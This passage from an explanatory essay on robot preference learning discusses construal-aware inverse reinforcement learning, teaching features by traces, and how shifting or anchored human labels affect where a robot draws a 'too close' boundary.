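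After such a revision, the person doesn't have to go through all their old demonstrations again. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes relabelling cases automatically when the new definition settles them and asking people only about the rest. If the robot recorded how full the cup was on most trips, it could apply the new rule to those trips and ask the person about the few it has no record for.

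Seeing several demonstrations side by side may help people judge them. In the Assess MS project, neurologists graded short videos of patients with multiple sclerosis. According to the University of Cambridge notes, letting them arrange videos in sets, instead of grading each one, improved the algorithm's accuracy by 10 per cent. Choosing videos to maximise information gain worked poorly, because comparing similar videos is more tiring than comparing very different ones. A person could likewise arrange ten passes from worst to best before deciding where "too close" begins.

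The closest evidence for robots comes from *FARPLS* (2024), a system that helps people compare pairs of robot trajectories. It draws attention to features of the trajectories and suggests a break when someone answers inconsistently. People who used it had an average consistency score of 0.89, significantly higher than the 0.79 for people who used a basic version. The system combines several kinds of help, so the breaks may have contributed as much as any clearer idea of what to look for. Another limitation is that people judged trajectories rather than giving demonstrations.

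### When the person pictures the scene differently

Sorting demonstrations doesn't help if the person's concept is settled but the machine misunderstands how they see the scene. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues study this problem in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They use the word "construal" for the simplified picture of a task that a person uses to plan. People leave out details to save effort, and sometimes they leave out one that matters.

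In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know the building is unlocked, she goes to the fast-food restaurant, and an observer who knows it is concludes that she prefers fast food.

Standard IRL makes the observer's mistake, because it assumes that the person plans with the true map, T:

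P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R, T) × P(R)

The alternative is to infer the reward R together with the map the person has in mind, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | τ) ∝ P(τ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Suppose Alice makes three trips. On the first, an ordinary street leads to a bakery, and she goes there. On the other two, the way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she goes to a fast-food restaurant instead. Suppose also that she picks her favourite 95 per cent of the time when both places seem reachable. A machine that assumes she knows every shortcut counts one choice for the bakery and two against it, and gives a 95 per cent probability that she prefers fast food. A machine that also allows for the possibility that she overlooks shortcuts, and initially treats both possibilities as equally likely, gives a 91 per cent probability that she prefers the bakery.

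Alice's apparent inconsistency allows the machine to work this out. If the bakery had been behind an unlocked building on all three trips and she had always chosen fast food, the second machine would have favoured the wrong answer, giving a 65 per cent probability that she prefers fast food.

The researchers tested both kinds of inference on simulated people crossing three small grids whose obstacles had passable notches. One simulated person preferred a pink goal but overlooked the notches, so they reached it in only one grid and went to a yellow goal in the other two. The model that inferred only a reward was confident that this person preferred yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred pink. When the simulated people understood the notches, the two models did about equally well.

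The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people. At least 98 per cent identified the preferred goal in three of the four scenarios, and 70 per cent did in the scenario that misled the reward-only model. Their answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and 0.757 with the reward-only model's, though each figure is based on just four scenarios. The researchers also made the task easier than ordinary life by explaining in the instructions that some walkers might not notice the notches, and that walkers always choose their favourite goal if they think they can reach it.

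A formula in the paper limits how much reward a machine can lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

R_max is the largest reward for a single step, and the mismatch, which runs from 0 to 2, measures how far the person's map differs from the true one. The limit is too loose to be useful in the paper's example. Someone who thinks a passable notch is solid has a mismatch of 2, so with γ = 0.9 the limit is 180 × R_max, but two ways of behaving can never differ by more than 20 × R_max at that γ. The simulations are therefore better evidence of the danger than the formula.

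The joint model worked because the researchers knew that notches were the only thing anyone might overlook. In a kitchen, a person might overlook or misunderstand almost anything, and the researchers acknowledge that a simple list of possible construals would not be enough. Asking the person may be more practical. For example, a robot that knows of a gap behind the lamp could point it out and see whether the person then takes the detour.

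### Teaching the machine a concept it lacks

A machine can also lack the person's concept. Suppose someone wants a robot to keep a cup away from the space above a laptop, but the robot measures only the cup's height and how upright it is. Demonstrations are an inefficient way to teach the missing feature, because the robot has to infer both what the feature is and how much it matters at once. From one demonstration, it might infer that the person likes curved paths.

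Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, separate these two jobs. The person first teaches the feature with feature traces, movements that run from where the feature is strongest to where it is weakest. To teach closeness to a laptop, they place the robot's hand directly above the laptop and move it outwards until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeat in other directions.

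The person never has to put a number on closeness. Every earlier position in a trace should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 51 positions gives 1,275 ordered pairs. A neural network φ learns to predict which position in a pair has more of the feature:

P(s has more than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This has the same form as the noisily rational model for a choice between two options, but it describes the feature, not the person's preference. Training also pushes all starting positions towards one high value and all end positions towards one low value. Once the robot has the feature, the person gives ordinary demonstrations, and the robot uses maximum-entropy IRL to learn how much weight to give it.

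Bobu and colleagues found that traces on a real robot arm produced features close to the true ones. Novices could also teach useful features, though because of the pandemic they did so online with a simulated arm. When people taught a whole reward from scratch, learning the features first usually worked better than learning everything from demonstrations. The results were less clear when the features came from the novices' noisier traces.

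Feature traces suit people whose concept is settled, and the researchers assume that the person has "some consistent internal preference ordering" over trajectories. Suppose someone's traces end at 20 centimetres on Monday and at 40 on Tuesday, because they have become more cautious. The two traces then contradict each other in training. Tuesday's trace passes through 20 centimetres on its way to 40, so 20 should score higher than 40, but both are end positions, so they should score the same. The method lets the person avoid this by saying that Monday's trace ended partway down the scale, but they would have to realize that their idea has changed.

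On both days, closeness falls as the cup moves away. A robot could keep this ordering and treat the difference between the days about the end of the scale as a sign that the person has not decided how far is far enough.

### Does asking uncover the concept or create it?

Before anyone asked, there may have been no fact about whether 22 centimetres was too close. The University of Cambridge notes contrast two views of what people do when they label examples. On one view, the system is discovering what the person wants, and each label is evidence. On the other, labelling is a kind of programming in which the person decides how the system should behave. If the second view is right about the passes at 20 and 25 centimetres, the person made one decision on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, and neither was an error.

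Answering questions seems to change how people answer. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared what annotators wrote about attempts at social influence before and after they had gained experience of the task. Their later descriptions of the intentions behind an attempt were more detailed in 60.1 per cent of cases. Of their answers about consequences, 335 moved towards describing consequences as possible and 74 towards describing them as definite. The paper suggests that this may show growing competence, but a more careful answer isn't necessarily closer to what the annotator thought at the start.

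People usually trust the later answer because the person has seen more by then. By Tuesday they have watched a full cup go by, and it is their laptop that is at risk. There is a better reason to trust the later answer if they revised it with the old one in front of them, because they have considered Monday's decision and rejected it, whereas on Monday they had no chance to consider Tuesday's. This reason applies to later answers in structured labelling. It doesn't apply when people label the same pages again after four weeks without seeing their earlier labels, because they are not revising the first set.

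However, a person's later answer may differ only because they are more tired. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) report that the labels Microsoft's search engine, Bing, buys from crowd workers vary with the time of day, the day of the week, fatigue, and anchoring, in which an earlier item influences the judgement of a later one. They argue that these effects are not simply error, because they match what is known about how people function. These effects would therefore recur, and could push a person's later answers in a consistent direction.

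Anchoring is a particular worry when the machine chooses the cases. A pass at 20 centimetres may look generous after several at 5, but reckless after several at 50. The robot could then learn a boundary that depends largely on the order of its own questions. Suggested groups could have a similar effect. In the study by Peng and colleagues, people failed to reject a wrong suggestion about a fifth of the time, even though the researchers had told them the goal.

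A robot could test for this by starting with the near passes in one session and the far ones in another. If the person draws the line at about 25 centimetres both times, the order probably had little influence. If they draw it at 15 and then at 35, the line is movable, and the robot shouldn't treat the second answer as a correction of the first. It could also show the person two of their conflicting answers, without saying which is older, and ask which they stand by.

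How much weight the later answer should get also depends on what it is used for. A revision that the person made with their earlier answers in view is probably the best available guide to where the robot should carry the cup from now on, but it is a poor guide to what they meant before. If the robot applies Tuesday's 28-centimetre line to Monday's demonstrations, it will count the passes at 20 and 25 centimetres as mistakes and underestimate how reliably the person demonstrates. It would do better to interpret each set by the concept the person had at the time, and to record the distances between 18 and 28 centimetres as undecided. When the table has plenty of room, the robot can keep at least 28 centimetres away, and ask again only when that would mean a long detour.
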